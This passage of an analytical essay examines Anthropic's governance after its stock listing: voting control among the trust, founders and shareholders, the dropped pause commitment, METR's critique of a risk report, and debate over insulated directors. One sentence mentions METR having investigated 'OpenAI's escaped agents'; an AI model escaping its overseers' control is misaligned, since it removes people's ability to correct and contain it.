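If the trustees thought management was neglecting safety and wanted to replace the directors, they could immediately change their own three but would need a fourth vote for a majority. If the seventh director sided with the three elected by the founders, the trust would lose by four votes to three, and it could not remove that director without the committee's consent. The founders would also need a fourth vote, so the seventh director would decide the outcome. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told Ortutay that the trustees "may not be able to remove a majority". Public shareholders could not replace any director, even if they all voted together, unless the founders were deadlocked.

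The founders could block a sale of the company at the shareholder vote, because Delaware law requires both the board and the shareholders to approve a merger. The trust's three directors could block it on the board if the seventh director joined them, but if the seventh sided with the founders, a sale that the trust opposed could probably go through. A hostile bidder who bought every Class A share would still have only 49.9 per cent of the votes, so the takeover that Hart and Zingales describe, in which a bidder buys out shareholders and drops a costly commitment, would fail.

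Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, its directors can also refuse a generous takeover offer for the sake of its mission. Gadinis contrasts this with Twitter, whose directors, in his view, had to accept Elon Musk's 2022 bid because the price was so high, whatever they thought of him as an owner.

The rules for changing the trust itself have been the hardest to establish. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) described three routes:

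- The trustees and the shareholders could agree on a change.
- The trustees and the directors could agree on one, but only until the trust gained the power to elect most of the board.
- A large enough majority of shareholders could act without the trustees. The majority required would grow over time.

The last route was meant as a "failsafe" for investors, but outsiders had trouble finding it in the company's charter. In *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, AI Lab Watch quotes an 85 per cent voting threshold from an earlier version of the charter, but doubts that this was the override Anthropic had described. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026) found no provision in the September 2026 charter that let shareholders overrule the trust, and inferred that the mechanism must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

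Mowshowitz concludes from the share-offering document that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. Together they would win the third dispute, which public shareholders could not win alone. This considerably weakens the separation of money from control because the founders and many employees own shares, unlike the trustees. At the first day's closing price, each founder's shares were worth about $23 billion before any gifts.

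### Has Anthropic drifted?

Anthropic kept its stated purpose when it listed. Its charter still commits it to developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. However, the founders' share is new, and it changed the rules on who controls the company.

The founders gained most from the change. Before the listing, investors with voting preferred shares elected one director, Yasmin Razavi, and the ordinary shareholders elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, the chief executive and president. Now the founders' votes decide all three seats, so investors have lost power over the board rather than gained it.

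The trust has also been slow to use its power. It filled its fourth seat in April 2026 by appointing Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, but another of its directors, Jay Kreps, resigned in May, and his seat was still empty in early October. That left three directors whom the trust had chosen and three whom it had not, with Dario Amodei entitled to break ties. The trust therefore lacked a working majority for about five months, and this required no action by investors.

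Spending provides little evidence either way. Anthropic put 846.8 million non-voting shares, about 5 per cent of the company, into a Public Benefit Fund, and they were worth about $82 billion at the close of the first day of trading. The size of the fund does not show how Anthropic divides its staff and computing power between safety and products.

### The promise to pause

The case for drift is strongest in Anthropic's safety policy. The Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed Anthropic to pause training more powerful models if it could not put the necessary safeguards in place. In a new version in February 2026, Anthropic dropped that commitment, separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and promised regular public reports on risk.

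Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that Anthropic would not help anyone by stopping while its competitors pressed ahead. The company also cited the difficulty of measuring dangerous capabilities and the slow progress of regulation.

Anthropic takes a similar position in the share-offering document. On Mowshowitz's reading, it is willing to have outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do, but will carry out the rest of "Pacing the Frontier", its proposals for controlling the speed of AI development, only if the industry does so together. It also told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it didn't use AI to develop better AI faster.

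The promise Anthropic dropped could have cost it a great deal of money, so dropping it is good evidence of drift from a founding commitment, but weaker evidence that the people who pay Anthropic caused the change. A laboratory with no shareholders might have made the same choice if it believed its mission required it to stay at the frontier. At the time, the trust had chosen at most three directors, and there is no public record of the trustees objecting.

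METR, the evaluator that investigated OpenAI's escaped agents, concluded in November 2026 that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much AI was accelerating the company's progress. Using internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

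Anthropic published its position five days after that estimate, in an amendment to the share-offering document. It accepted that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, but said it based this on what it expected from future models "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The two organisations therefore agreed that the threshold applied, but it is unclear whether they agreed on how much AI had already accelerated progress.

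Anthropic deserves some credit for giving METR the data behind the criticism. But it redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. The understatement has no obvious financial motive. Reporting less acceleration might postpone safeguards, but it would also make the company look less impressive to potential investors.

### Decisions that cost money

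Anthropic has turned down revenue at least twice. In September 2025 it stopped selling to companies under majority Chinese ownership, and later estimated the lost revenue at several hundred million dollars. In February 2026 it refused to let the US military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, although it had a defence contract worth up to $200 million.

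The Department of War responded by designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which also threatened its sales to military contractors. In August a federal court ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. In October, Axios described the litigation as still continuing.

Both decisions are fairly strong evidence that Anthropic will give up money for its principles. The refusal to the military is stronger evidence because the company kept to it after the government had begun to retaliate, though the dispute also brought it favourable publicity and new users. Management made both decisions, and nothing public suggests that the trustees had to insist, so neither is evidence that the trust works.

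The trust can install three directors even if the founders and every investor oppose them. No one has reported the trust removing a director, its directors outvoting management, or a bid for the company that the founders or the trust had to defeat. On paper, electing the board independently of share ownership is therefore a strong safeguard against outside shareholders, but a weaker one against the founders and staff.

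Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told Ortutay that the real test would come when public benefit "becomes costly". For the trust, that would be a decision in which the founders wanted the money but the directors elected by the trustees did not.

### Pressure from people who cannot outvote the founders

Companies that fund Anthropic can still influence it without votes. At OpenAI in 2023, staff and Microsoft, a supplier, forced the board to reverse its firing of Sam Altman even though neither had a vote. Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares in Anthropic, but they also supply it with computing power that it could not easily get elsewhere.

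Anthropic's contracts add to the pressure. The company had committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, and at that rate the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue. Anthropic can meet them only if it grows quickly or keeps raising money. Even a director who cared nothing for shareholders would have to think hard before delaying a profitable model, because the company would still owe its suppliers the money.

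Employees have a more personal interest. They could sell 10 per cent of their shares on the first day of trading, according to *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026). This makes them less dependent on the company's future, but they still have reason to worry about the price of the other 90 per cent. As holders of Class E shares, they may also have a say in whether the founders can overrule the trust.

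This objection has some good replies. Before the offering, Anthropic had $131 billion left of the $141 billion it had raised, by Mowshowitz's count, so no single investor could quickly leave it short of cash. The founders can also ignore a falling share price without losing their jobs, unlike the managers of most listed companies. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) predicts that the company will spend its first years on the market asking investors for patience while it uses up billions of dollars. Investors who dislike that can sell their shares, but they can't force a change of policy.

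These replies work better against investors than against suppliers and staff. Anthropic keeps the money it has already raised when a shareholder sells, but it loses skills when an engineer resigns and computing capacity when a cloud company ends a contract. The trust has no special protection against either loss.

### Are insulated directors the greater danger?

Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School think critics have focused too much on commercial pressure. They argue from the example of Ben & Jerry's that directors whom investors cannot remove may overreach and damage both the investors and the mission (Governance Intelligence, *OpenAI, Anthropic and the governance risks of ‘self-appointed mission guardians’*, 2026).

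When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed that an independent board would protect the brand's social mission. The board largely chose its own successors. Its disagreements with Unilever stayed mostly private until 2021, when Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli-controlled territories. Lawsuits followed, and several US state pension funds sold their Unilever holdings. Fried and Reiter link the dispute to billions of dollars in lost market value. Unilever later transferred the local sales rights to someone else, so the sales continued against the board's wishes.

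Fried and Reiter see the same pattern in Altman's dismissal. The OpenAI board endangered the investors' money, and several prominent safety researchers later left the company. They regard Anthropic as safer for investors because a large majority of shareholders could remove the guardians. They call this power a "kill switch" and accept that it makes the guardians less effective at protecting safety, since the guardians know investors can overrule them.

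The listing seems to have changed that comparison. If Mowshowitz is right that overruling the trust now requires both the founders and the employees, investors no longer hold that power. Fried and Reiter would presumably find the new arrangement more dangerous for shareholders than the one they studied.

Two cases are a thin basis for a general rule, however, and both can support the opposite conclusion. The Ben & Jerry's board failed because Unilever could transfer the sales rights without its agreement, and the OpenAI board failed because staff and Microsoft could wreck the company. Each board had too little power to make its decision last, which is an argument for giving such boards more power, or for preventing them from starting disputes they can't win. Harm to investors also doesn't prove that an organisation failed if it had warned them it might put its mission first. Anthropic's shareholders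 knew about the trust and the founders' share when they bought.

The argument about the long term is harder to answer. Fried told Fortune (2026) that governance "has to work for the long term", and that designers should imagine successors who are less agreeable than the people in charge now. Anthropic's trustees choose their own successors, as the Ben & Jerry's board largely did. While the founders remain, they can restrain a reckless trust through their votes and their veto over the seventh director. Once five of them have left, only the three directors elected by public shareholders would remain to oppose the trust, and nobody can know today who its trustees will be.
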